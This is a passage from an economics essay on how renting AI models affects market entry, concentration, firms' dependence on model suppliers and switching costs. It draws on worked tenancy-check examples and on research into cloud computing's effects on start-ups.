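Another competitor reduces both the margin on each sale and the number of sales each firm makes, so each firm's earnings are inversely proportional to the square of N + 1. If c is unchanged, a tenfold fall in F therefore multiplies N + 1 by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. But renting raises c. If a is $10 and c rises from $1 to $4, a − c falls from $9 to $6, and the same tenfold fall in F multiplies N + 1 by only about 2.1.

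The table shows the formula's results for two markets, rounded down to whole firms. In both markets, the landlord willing to pay the most would pay just under $10 for a check. The price falls by $1 for every 100,000 checks offered for sale in the large market and for every 10,000 in the small one.

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm builds (F = $600,000, c = $1) | 2 firms, $4.00 a check | No firms |
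| Every firm rents (F = $60,000, c = $4) | 6 firms, $4.86 a check | 1 firm, $7.00 a check |
| Every firm rents at no extra cost per check (F = $60,000, c = $1) | 10 firms, $1.82 a check | 2 firms, $4.00 a check |

In the large market, renting AI raises the number of firms from two to six, but landlords pay 86 cents more per check than they would if two firms built their own. Renting makes it easier for a founder to enter the market, but also for competitors to follow. Each of the six firms earns about $13,000 after its fixed cost, compared with $300,000 for each of the two builders, and a seventh renting firm would make all of them unprofitable.

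The formula also assumes that all firms have the same costs. If two builders already serve the large market at $4, a renter whose own cost is $4 earns nothing on a sale, so the option to rent brings in no new firms. In the small market, even a monopolist could earn only about $200,000 before paying its fixed cost, so nobody would spend $600,000 on building, and the product exists only because a firm can rent. Cheap AI may therefore increase entry more in niches that nobody served, such as checking mooring agreements for houseboats, than in markets where a newcomer has to beat a large firm.

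### Why cheap entry can leave a market concentrated

A barrier to entry is a cost or disadvantage that a newcomer faces and an established firm does not, or no longer does. A cost that falls equally for both may therefore leave the barrier unchanged. Suppose a company that already sells rent-collection software to landlords decides to offer tenancy checks too, renting the same model as the founders. The founders spend $60,000, including $25,000 on data rights and finding their first customers. The company already has the data rights and customers, so it spends $35,000. If both had to build the model, the founders would spend $600,000 and the company $575,000. The founders' disadvantage is $25,000 either way, but it rises from 4 percent of their upfront cost when both build to 42 percent when both rent.

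Renting removes one barrier to entry. If the company had already built its own checker, the founders would once have needed $600,000 to match it. Now they need $60,000, so the company's head start is worth much less.

Advertising can use up some of the money a venture saves by renting AI. Suppose each landlord buys five checks, so a new customer is worth $30 to the venture before advertising. A venture that is the only bidder for the top place on a search page might pay $5 per new customer, but when several similar firms bid, the price can rise almost to $30. For a venture selling 100,000 checks to 20,000 landlords, an increase from $5 to $25 reduces profit from $440,000 to $40,000, and most of what the founders saved by renting goes to the search engine.

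The economist John Sutton called spending on advertising and quality an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how much to spend, partly in response to each other. Technology, by contrast, sets the cost of the smallest workable factory. If firms pay only for setting up, a growing market attracts more of them and each has a smaller share. Where customers respond to a better or more famous product, growth also makes it worthwhile to spend more, because the improvement pays off over more sales. The leading firms spend more as the market grows, and the others have to match them or lose customers, so the market can stay concentrated however large it gets.

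In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, tended to be less concentrated in larger markets, but those that advertised heavily did not follow that pattern.

Under the free-entry formula, such spending can quickly cancel the advantage of a cheap start. If each renter in the large market has to spend another $240,000 on advertising just to keep its share, the market can support two firms instead of six. That is the same number as when everyone built, but the price is now $6 a check instead of $4. The effect would be less severe if the advertising reached landlords who had never heard of the service, because it would then enlarge the market as well as move customers between firms.

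Competition over quality can escalate in the same way. Once every firm has the same model, a tenancy service might try to stand out by paying lawyers to test it or by insuring landlords against missed clauses. How far it escalates depends on how similar the customers are. A service for student housing need not match the budget of one for office leases, since few of its customers would switch.

A rented model also doesn't supply everything that customers pay for. A new venture can use one to read tenancy agreements on its first day, but it still lacks ten years of records showing which clauses led to disputes. A company that already sells rent-collection software can offer the new service to landlords when they log in each month, while the founders have to pay to reach each landlord. Landlords may also prefer a name they know, because they can't easily tell whether a report has missed something.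 As models get cheaper, the firms that own these scarcer assets are better placed to charge for them.

### Concentration as AI spreads

Established firms can also adopt AI, so its spread may first strengthen them and later weaken them. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) presents a model of the US economy with this result. In the model, more productive firms are larger. A firm that adopts AI can replace some ordinary labour with a combination of AI and specialised staff, but it must first pay a fixed cost, such as the expense of reorganising work and training employees. Only firms above a certain level of productivity find adoption worthwhile.

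When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs further and gain market share, but some smaller firms also start to use it and win share back. Suppose adoption costs $300,000, a large firm sells a million units, and its small rivals sell 100,000 each. If AI saves $1 a unit, only the large firm adopts it. If cheaper AI raises the saving to $2, the large firm gains more share, and the small firms still don't adopt it because they would spend $300,000 to save $200,000. At $4 they adopt it too, and the large firm's lead starts to shrink.

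In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The peak comes at about the same point if the fixed cost of adoption falls instead of the price of AI, because the first firms to respond are still among the largest tenth. Concentration also rises and then falls when firms can improve the AI with their own data, although that ability might be expected to favour large firms throughout.

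In the model, as the fixed cost of adopting AI falls, the average markup (the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of producing one more unit) first rises and then falls. Cheaper AI raises the markup throughout, because firms that use AI keep part of the saving. AI-as-a-service lowers both the fixed cost of adoption and the price of AI, so the model gives no clear forecast for markups in a market where it spreads. Industries could become less concentrated without markups falling.

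The number of firms selling goods in the model is fixed. "Entry" means that an existing firm starts to use AI, and the only new firms are AI producers. The model can therefore show small firms catching up with large ones, but not founders starting firms they could not have afforded before. Small firms can catch up without more firms being founded. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, by Lu, Phillips and Yang, found that AI adoption had no effect on entry in China.

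Firooz and colleagues also looked for the pattern in US data. They measured AI use by the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills, and concentration by the sales of publicly listed companies. They compared industries where AI hiring grew quickly with others in the same broad sector. The table gives the change associated with one standard deviation of extra growth in AI hiring. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of firms' squared market shares, so it is higher when a few firms dominate.

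| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of industry sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 points |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

Neither of the later estimates for concentration differs significantly from zero. Both are precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one, so a loss of statistical power alone does not explain the change. The link with markups persisted, which Firooz and colleagues take as a sign that AI has spread because it became cheaper, rather than because the cost of adopting it fell. However, the earlier markup result disappears when they include industries with fewer than five listed firms.

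These are correlations, and job advertisements are an awkward measure of rented AI. A firm that builds its own models has to advertise for specialists, but one that uses an API may never do so. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data on building AI in-house and data on outsourcing it can lead to different conclusions. As renting spread, AI hiring probably became a worse guide to which firms were using AI, and that alone could have weakened the link with concentration. The search terms may have added to the problem, since they include "workflow automation" and "transformers", a word that also appears in advertisements for electricians. But such noise should have weakened the link with markups too, and that link barely changed.

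Concentration figures based on listed companies also exclude unlisted start-ups. If a start-up took a tenth of an industry's customers from the listed firms, its sales would not appear in the figures. Measured concentration could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which listed firms lost the most.

### Has adoption passed the turning point?

Firooz and colleagues argue that concentration should now fall as AI spreads, because about 18 percent of US firms use it, which is above the turning point of 15 percent. The 18 percent figure comes from a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The figure was 32 percent when weighted by employment, because large firms were more likely to use AI.

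The gap between 15 and 18 percent is too small to support a strong conclusion. The fitted model gives an adoption rate of 15.2 percent instead of 18, which puts the US economy almost exactly at the peak. Later figures strengthen the argument. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* includes a table of Census results showing that 25.0 percent of businesses used AI in the survey period that ended on 1 November 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same figure and reports that 28.2 percent expected to be using AI within six months.

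The definition of adoption matters more than the extra seven points. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers by firm size. Under the old question, adoption rose from 3–5 percent in late 2023 to 7–13 percent by September 2025. On that measure, adoption was still below the turning point for almost all the years when the link between AI and concentration had vanished. The model would have predicted rising concentration in those years.

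Other measures put adoption far above 15 percent. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70 percent of senior executives surveyed in four countries said their firms used AI. The 15 percent comes from a model fitted to the Census figures. Fitting the model to a different measure would probably move the turning point as well, so these higher figures don't show that the economy is long past the peak.

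The Census figures by firm size also fit the model only in part. A fixed cost of adoption should make AI use rise steadily with firm size, but it does so only at the top of the size range.

| Employees | Share using AI, six-survey average to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use barely varies with size, and the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen people. A subscription or an API account costs very little to start, so small firms may face almost no fixed cost of adoption. However, the survey counts a three-person firm that only uses a chatbot to write invoices the same as one that has reorganised its work. Lichtenberg also reports that growth in AI use has slowed among firms with fewer than ten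 employees.

### Cheaper computing and readier data

*Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) offers another test of who gains when AI gets cheaper. It studies firms between 2000 and 2023, using two changes in technology: Amazon's launch of rented computing in 2006 and the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's theory, firms learn from data by processing it, and a firm with more raw data than it can process does worse.

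Cheaper computing should then most help firms that have accumulated unused data. Their results for the Amazon launch support this, since firms with a lot of data gained the most. Any firm could rent servers on the same terms, but a start-up with no customer records had less data to process on them, so equal access to cheap computing increased the advantage of firms that already had data, which was scarce.

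The transformer had the opposite effect. In the theory, data already processed by someone else can substitute for a firm's own computing. The 2025 version of *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* reports that access to such data narrowed the gap between firms with strong AI and those with little. Firooz and colleagues describe the firms that benefited as small. A language model fits this account well because its supplier has already processed an enormous amount of text into a form a new firm can use.

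The second result is weaker evidence about AI-as-a-service than it may appear. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the data include only about a year in which ordinary firms could easily rent a capable language model. For most of the period after 2017, a firm needed specialists to get much out of a transformer.

Both effects can also occur in the same market. A rented model can analyze a standard tenancy agreement about as well for the founders as for the rent-collection company, which removes an advantage the company might once have had. But the company can also use the model to analyze its payment records and tell landlords which clauses tend to precede missed rent, which the founders can't do because they have no such records.

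## Dependence on model suppliers

When a venture rents a model, the supplier bears the fixed costs of training it and building the data centres, and recovers them through the price of each token. The venture avoids the risk of that investment but depends on a company that can change its prices, terms or products.

Suppose a supplier spends $1 billion training a model, charges $3 per million tokens and pays $1.20 per million to run it. The supplier keeps $1.80 per million, so it has to sell about 556 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. If a price war cuts the price to $1.50, it has to sell six times as many. Because the $1 billion is already spent, the supplier does better to keep selling at $1.50 than to stop, but the remaining 30 cents per million may not pay for the next model. Price-war prices may therefore not last, which makes it risky for customers to base a business plan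 on them.

The supplier that sells the most tokens can spread the cost of training most thinly, which is one reason to expect few suppliers.

### Why suppliers may stay few

Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that suppliers spread the cost of training over many uses as well as many customers, since the same model can copyedit, plan holidays and find errors in code. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. The free-entry formula gave six renting firms in the large tenancy market. Tripling the fixed cost leaves room for only three, unless the market also triples in size. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

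The main worry is that the market for AI models will tip, as many digital platform markets did when years of losses left one or two survivors. Some of the forces behind tipping are weaker here. For example, a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. But customers tend to stay with what they know, and a lab with the best model can use it to develop the next one faster.

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. It starts from an older theory that an innovator's profits depend on who controls the knowledge behind an invention and who controls the other assets needed to sell it. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for instance, still dominate synthetic insulin sales decades after patents expired. Knowledge about AI models spreads as engineers change jobs, so secrecy is unlikely to keep rivals out for long. But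 a supplier also needs computing power, systems for serving customers, safety procedures and private training data, and large technology companies control much of this.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected newcomers to work in the "application layer", building products on other companies' models much as developers build apps for Apple's and Google's phones. Most founders want to build applications anyway. The tenancy founders, for example, don't want to train a frontier model, and being limited to applications harms them only if the model's owner can dictate terms.

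### More models and more hosts

The market has become less concentrated since these forecasts. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for suppliers fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly the change from a market of two equal-sized firms to one of five. The market is still highly concentrated under US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

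The market leaders also change often. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had a model that beat the original GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among the leading models and their creators, and attributed much of the growth in supply to open-weight entrants.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for openness was a single "rogue" technology giant, namely Meta, that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. After Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced improved versions within weeks. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, now release open models, so openness no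 longer depends on one firm's strategy.

Having more suppliers doesn't help every customer equally. Du found that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's records, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. It concluded that closed suppliers keep their pricing power where the work is critical. Because this compares different models, and cheaper ones are often worse, it can't show how many customers would leave a supplier that raised its price. But the difference in use is far smaller than the 12 percent increase that Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies for a host of an open model that cuts its price by 10 percent. Customers seem much more willing to change hosts than models.

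### A change in price or billing

Anthropic's treatment of outside agent tools in 2026 shows how quickly a supplier can change its terms. OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, runs AI agents continuously, and many of its users paid for the underlying Claude model through a flat subscription. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Anthropic announced late on a Friday that subscriptions would no longer cover such tools. The change took effect on Saturday 4 April. Customers could still use Claude with OpenClaw but had to pay by use. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email in which Anthropic offered them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription.

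In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring outside tools back into its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that the credit would be $20 on the cheapest plan, Pro, and that further use would be charged at the standard API rate. If a founder's agents used tokens worth $300 at API prices, she would pay $20 for Pro and $280 for the tokens beyond her credit. That total of $300 is what she would pay without a subscription, whereas under the old terms she paid $20 if she stayed within the plan's limits.

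The plan was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused it that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that outside apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly API credits to some plans without changing that rule. A founder who had rebuilt her product in April to avoid the new charge might have found by summer that the work was unnecessary.

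Anthropic had a plausible reason for the change, since agents that run all day use far more computing than a person typing questions. The change did not affect ventures that already paid by the token, but it put at risk those that had used a flat subscription as a cheap supply of tokens and had little contractual protection. In a separate dispute, Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company asked a California court to dismiss claims that it had misled subscribers about how much use its expensive plans included.

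### Loss of access

A government order can also suddenly cut a venture off from a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disagreed with the order but had to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. On 1 July, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

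If the tenancy founders sell 100,000 checks a year and can sell none for two weeks, they lose about 3,800 sales and $23,000 in contribution. They might also lose some customers permanently. In this case, Anthropic's other models kept working, so a venture that had tested its product on one of them could have continued operating.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on who could access an export-controlled model through their software, including foreign employees and contractors. A large company probably has a compliance department to handle this, but two founders with a developer abroad would have to work it out themselves.

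Computing shortages can also restrict access, though less severely. Anthropic had tightened its usage limits at peak times before it changed its subscription terms. In a post that Axios quoted, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote, "Capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully," and said the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. A venture can protect itself against shortages by paying for committed capacity, but this brings back a fixed cost and would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

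### Withdrawal of a model

Suppliers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 and several other models on 1 April 2027. The listed version of GPT-5.1 dates from 13 November 2025, so it will have lasted less than 17 months.

Six months is usually enough to move an ordinary product to a newer model. The move is harder for a venture that has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, because OpenAI shuts down the tuned versions along with the original. Suppose the tenancy founders paid lawyers to mark up 2,000 agreements and used them to tune a model. When OpenAI shuts down the original, the founders still have the marked-up agreements but lose the use of the tuned model, because OpenAI holds its parameters.

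Normally they could tune the replacement on the same agreements. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to an email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, though their tuned models will run until OpenAI withdraws the base models. After that, the founders will have to get the same results through better instructions, or tune an open model that another company hosts.

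Suppliers can also withdraw the tools they build around a model. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, on 30 November. It set the same closing date for a feature that stored customers' reusable prompts on OpenAI's system. Founders who keep their prompts and agent logic in their own code have less to rebuild.

### Competition from the supplier

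A supplier that sees a product succeed can sell its own version. It has a cost advantage because it doesn't pay the markup it charges its customers. In the tenancy example, the founders pay $3 per check for the model and $1 for everything else. If running the model costs the supplier $1.20 per check, each check would cost it $2.20, not counting product development. At a price of $4, it would earn $1.80 per check, as much as it earns by selling tokens to the founders, who would earn nothing at that price.

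Landlords who had been paying $10 would gain. Korinek and Vipra list this as a benefit of vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, because it removes one of the markups. The danger is that a supplier can also favour its own product in other ways. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra note gave them an advantage over their competitors. A supplier can always give its own products the same early access.

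In 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, while other companies were selling coding tools that ran on Claude. Under the billing rules planned for June 2026, subscribers who ran Claude Code through Anthropic's interface would have used their subscription's ordinary limits, while those who ran it inside Zed's editor would have used a small separate credit. Zed called this a major cost increase for heavy users, who would have had a good reason to switch to Anthropic's interface.

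The case doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to weaken its competitors. Anthropic said that it had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used outside tools, and it paused the plan before it took effect. But a company like Zed can't easily tell whether a supplier needs to save computing capacity or wants to win over the company's users, and a change made for either reason would hurt the company.

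### What it costs to switch

Most of the cost of switching models comes from testing that the product still works, since changing the line of code that names the model takes only a minute. Suppose another supplier offers the tenancy founders a model that would save them 50 cents per check. The figures below are illustrative.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and adapting software (40 hours at $100) | $4,000 |
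| Running 1,200 past agreements through the new model at $2.50 each | $3,000 |
| Reviewing the 1,200 reports at $2 each | $2,400 |
| New contract and privacy terms | $3,000 |
| Moving 100 gigabytes of stored agreements at 9 cents a gigabyte | $9 |
| Total | $12,409 |

The switch pays for itself after about 24,800 checks. Prompts need rewriting because instructions that prevent one model's mistakes can cause new ones in another. The test of the new model has to be large because serious errors are rare. If the old model misses a clause in 2 percent of agreements and the new one in 4 percent, the founders need well over a thousand agreements to detect the difference reliably. They also need permission to send tenants' personal details to a new company. If they have six months left on a commitment of $5,000 a month, switching costs another $30,000, more than all the other switching costs combined.

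Korinek and Vipra suggest common API standards to make switching easier. These would reduce the programming needed to switch, but not the testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models, found that some models had many hosts but few users. One possible reason it lists is that customers have already put work into testing another model.

A venture has to repeat some of this work even if it never changes supplier. When a supplier withdraws a model, the founders must adapt their prompts and test the replacement, which costs $9,400 in this example. Renting therefore brings back a small fixed cost for maintenance, about $570 a month if each model lasts as long as GPT-5.1.

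A founder can get access to hundreds of models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, but switching to one of them is much harder. Most firms rely mainly on one model, and if it fails, a founder who has never tested another on her own work still needs weeks to prepare for the switch. An aggregator also can't supply a closed model that its owner has switched off. If the model is open, a customer can keep using it through another host or, as a last resort, run it herself.

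A founder can keep a second model ready by continually sending it some of her work. Suppose the tenancy founders use a tested backup for 5 percent of their 100,000 checks, at 50 cents more per check. That costs an extra $2,500 a year. If the backup saves them $23,000 in a two-week outage, it pays for itself as long as such an outage happens at least once every nine years. It also protects them against a price rise, but only if it comes from a different supplier.

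### What the law requires

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, has the most direct rules on switching. It lets customers of cloud services ("data processing services" in the Act) begin a switch with at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete it. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and from that date they may not charge for it at all.

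The Act defines these services as on-demand access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, and it covers software as well as servers. A model API sold by the token seems to fit. But lawmakers wrote the definition with cloud computing in mind and didn't mention AI models, so a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover selling a model's answers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for some older contracts, including those of smaller providers.

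Even if the Act covers model APIs, it would save the tenancy founders little. The ban on switching charges removes the $9 for moving their files, but they would still have to pay for rewriting prompts and testing. The Act also doesn't ban penalties for ending a contract early, so the $30,000 commitment could remain. Customers have a right to take their data but not the provider's trade secrets, and a supplier would probably claim that these include a tuned model's parameters. A provider may also keep charging the cost of data transfers when a customer uses two services side by side, so the founders might still have to pay to keep a backup supplier.

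The Data Act doesn't stop a supplier from raising its prices, retiring a model or competing with its customers. Korinek and Vipra suggest that a supplier whose model becomes a platform for other companies' products could fall under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how far designated "gatekeepers" can favour their own services. They also point to US utility law, which forbids electricity companies to charge similar customers different prices without good reason. A similar rule for AI could stop a supplier from offering a start-up worse terms than a larger rival, but discounts for buying more tokens might still be legal.

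## What cloud computing did to new firms

Start-ups went through a similar shift from fixed to variable costs after 2006, when Amazon began renting out servers. Economists can now follow the firms of that period from their first funding to their sale or closure, but it is too early to do this for firms built on rented AI models.

### Smaller first rounds

Amazon's services helped some industries much more than others. A travel website could run on rented servers straight away, while a company developing a cancer drug had little use for them. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this difference to study 8,961 US start-ups that raised their first venture round between 2002 and 2010. They sorted industries by how often companies described themselves with words such as "online" or "web". They then compared the eight industries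 that benefited from cloud computing with the others, which included drugs, semiconductors and medical devices, to see how each group changed after 2005.

First funding rounds shrank by about 20 percent in the industries that cloud computing helped, relative to other industries. Estimates range from 15 to 27 percent, or $670,000 to $1.3 million, depending on the method. Since some companies in those industries did not need Amazon's servers, the drop was probably larger for the ones that did.

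The researchers also calculated the total each start-up had raised in the years after its first round, including only start-ups that survived at least three years. The percentages below are converted from their estimates, and the last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Years since first round | Difference in total raised | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20% | −29% to −10% |
| 2 | −10% | −19% to +1% |
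| 3 | +1% | −10% to +13% |
| 4 | 0% | −11% to +13% |
| 5 | +4% | −9% to +18% |

By the third year the difference had disappeared, although the ranges are too wide to rule out a lasting saving of about 10%. Cloud computing seems to have postponed spending rather than reduced it for the companies that succeeded, much as a cheap test postpones it for the tenancy founders. The table omits start-ups that closed within three years, which probably saved the most because they never got as far as buying servers.

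Dropbox, which stores customers' files, is one example of this later spending. It started in 2007 and kept the files on Amazon's machines until 2015, then moved them to its own to reduce the cost of serving each customer. One of its vice-presidents explained that cloud providers are in business to make a profit.

Other things also made web companies cheaper to start in those years. Ewens and colleagues got similar results when they left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and when they left out mobile app companies. Free programming tools such as Ruby on Rails are harder to separate from cloud computing because they helped the same companies at about the same time. The researchers argue that these tools spread too early to explain the timing, but accept that they may have contributed.

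The data also leave out founders who no longer needed investors, so the cost of starting a web company may have fallen by more than the size of the first round suggests.

### "Spray and pray"

When start-ups need less money, an investor can back more of them. In the industries that cloud computing helped, the number of companies receiving a first venture round rose from about 375 a year before 2006 to more than 700 a year afterwards. In the other industries, it rose from about 350 to 450.

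With more companies to look after and no more time to do it, many investors adopted an approach known as "spray and pray", in which they put a little money into many start-ups, supervised them lightly and abandoned most of them after the first round. In the affected industries, investors who were already active before 2006 became about five percentage points less likely to take a board seat when they first invested in a company. For investors as a whole, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

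Investors backed founders with less experience than before. The average age of founding teams fell by about two years, from around 40, and teams became four or five percentage points less likely to include someone who had started a company before. These founders presumably needed more advice, yet their investors were giving less. Accelerators, which take on start-ups in batches and mentor them for a few months, provided some of the missing advice. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005, and by 2018 estimates of their number ranged from 300 to more than 2,000.

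The extra companies may have been long shots that deserved a chance, or simply worse companies. Ewens and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring how much a company's value rose between its first and second funding rounds. Suppose a start-up will be worth $30 million if its first year goes well and nothing if it doesn't. If investors give it a 20 percent chance, they initially value it at $6 million, and good news multiplies its value by five. If they give it a 10 percent chance, they value it at $3 million, and good news multiplies its value by ten. A worse company, with a 20 percent chance of being worth $15 million, also starts at $3 million, but good news multiplies its value by five.

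Companies in the affected industries that raised a second round rose in value by about a fifth more than before, compared with other industries. This suggests that many of the additional companies were long shots. But both valuations were available for only 1,066 start-ups, about one in eight, and companies may be more willing to disclose a valuation that makes them look successful.

### Did more of them fail?

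Ewens and colleagues conclude that start-ups in the affected industries became more likely to fail. Their detailed results support this only for companies backed by investors who were active before 2006, which became 5.4 percentage points more likely to fail. About half of all start-ups in the sample had failed by the end of 2015. Across all investors the increase was 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The companies that survived were sold or floated for more relative to the capital they had raised, but this increase is clear only for companies with established investors.

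The number of funded companies nearly doubled without a clear rise in the overall failure rate. That would be good for founders, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of several percentage points. Investors were also backing different people after 2005, so we can't tell from the estimate whether renting servers made any particular company less likely to fail.

Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, address that question more directly by looking at what businesses spent. They used Census Bureau records from 2006 to 2014 on about 26,600 US manufacturing plants a year, roughly 4,600 of which were no more than five years old. For each plant, they separated spending on outsourced computer services from the value of the computers it owned. They then estimated how each measure was related to the exit hazard, the chance that a plant still operating will close in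 a given period.

Among young plants, multiplying outsourced spending by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale), for example from $20,000 to $54,000 a year, went with a 4.9 percent lower hazard of closing. About 14.7 percent of young plants closed each year, so the rate would fall to 14.0 percent, or seven fewer closures a year per thousand plants. The same proportional increase in owned computers went with a 4.6 percent higher hazard, or about seven more closures per thousand. Older plants with more computers of their own were less likely to close, so owning computers seems to be a problem only for young plants.

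The result for outsourcing is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than economists usually want. A plant in trouble may also cut its spending on outside services before it closes, which would make outsourcing look safer than it is. The result for owned computers is harder to explain by this kind of bias, because managers who expect a plant to last have more reason to buy equipment for it, which should have made ownership look good for survival.

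Few of these plants resembled a start-up with two founders. The average young plant had 69 employees and $30 million in annual sales, and about 70 percent belonged to companies with more than one site. The Census Bureau didn't ask about cloud computing by name until 2017, so the figures for outsourced services also include data processing, technical advice and training.

### Why renting helped young plants

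Outsourcing was also associated with higher productivity at young plants, but only after 2009. Jin and McElheran link this to cloud services becoming available to ordinary companies, about three years after Amazon launched its cloud service. The recession also ended in 2009, but the recovery is a less likely explanation because the gains from owned computers did not change in the same way.

Spending 1 percent more on outsourced services went with sales 0.007 percent higher, for the same staff, materials and equipment. The average young plant spent only about $20,000 a year on these services. Doubling that would raise sales by about 0.5 percent, or $146,000. A gain that large is hard to believe, and part of it may reflect well-run plants buying more services.

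Jin and McElheran tried several methods of separating cause from effect. All the estimates were positive, but they varied widely in size. Most were between 0.007 and 0.031, while one method, which relied on the number of local data hosting and processing businesses, produced 0.402. That estimate implies that a plant could double a very small expense and raise its sales by about a third. They suggest that it reflects plants that are unusually sensitive to having a supplier nearby.

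Jin and McElheran's evidence on why outsourcing helped is more useful for thinking about AI. The gains were largest in industries where plants' use of their capacity varied a lot, which suggests that demand or supplies were hard to predict. Even older plants gained from outsourcing in those industries, though they lost slightly elsewhere. Young plants owned by larger companies showed a clear gain when they were in an industry new to their parent. These plants had a wealthy owner but didn't know their market, so the benefit can't have come mainly from saving scarce cash.

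Plant size did not explain the pattern either, because older plants did better with their own computers whether they were large or small. The gains were also no greater for plants likely to have trouble borrowing, such as those in places where property values had grown slowly. These results fit the idea that renting is valuable because a firm can stop paying when things go badly. But most plants in the sample have a parent company to pay the bills, so the sample is poorly suited to showing the effects of a shortage of money. For independent new firms, the estimated gain was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

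### Growth among young firms in Britain

DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, measured cloud use directly, from a British government survey of firms in 2013 and 2015. A firm may adopt cloud computing because it is growing, so they used the spread of fibre broadband, which began in 2009, to isolate the cloud's effect. Cloud services need fast uploads, and the speed of this kind of fibre connection drops from about 80 megabits a second over 200 metres of cable to 17 over 2,000 metres. Being close to upgraded telephone exchanges, some of which dated from the nineteenth century, therefore made a firm more likely to use the cloud for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

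The study covers 8,251 firms, a quarter of which were ten years old or younger in 2008. For these young firms, adopting the cloud increased employment by 14.3 percent and sales by 15.9 percent a year over the seven years to 2015. Older firms became more productive, but their employment and sales did not clearly grow.

An extra 14.3 percent a year is a very large effect. A firm that would otherwise have had ten employees in 2015 would have had about 25. Young firms in the data grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year, and a simple comparison of young firms that did and didn't adopt the cloud gives a difference of about 5 percent a year. DeStefano and colleagues think their method picks out the firms with the most to gain, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 percent a year, so 5 percent may be closer to the truth for a typical young firm.

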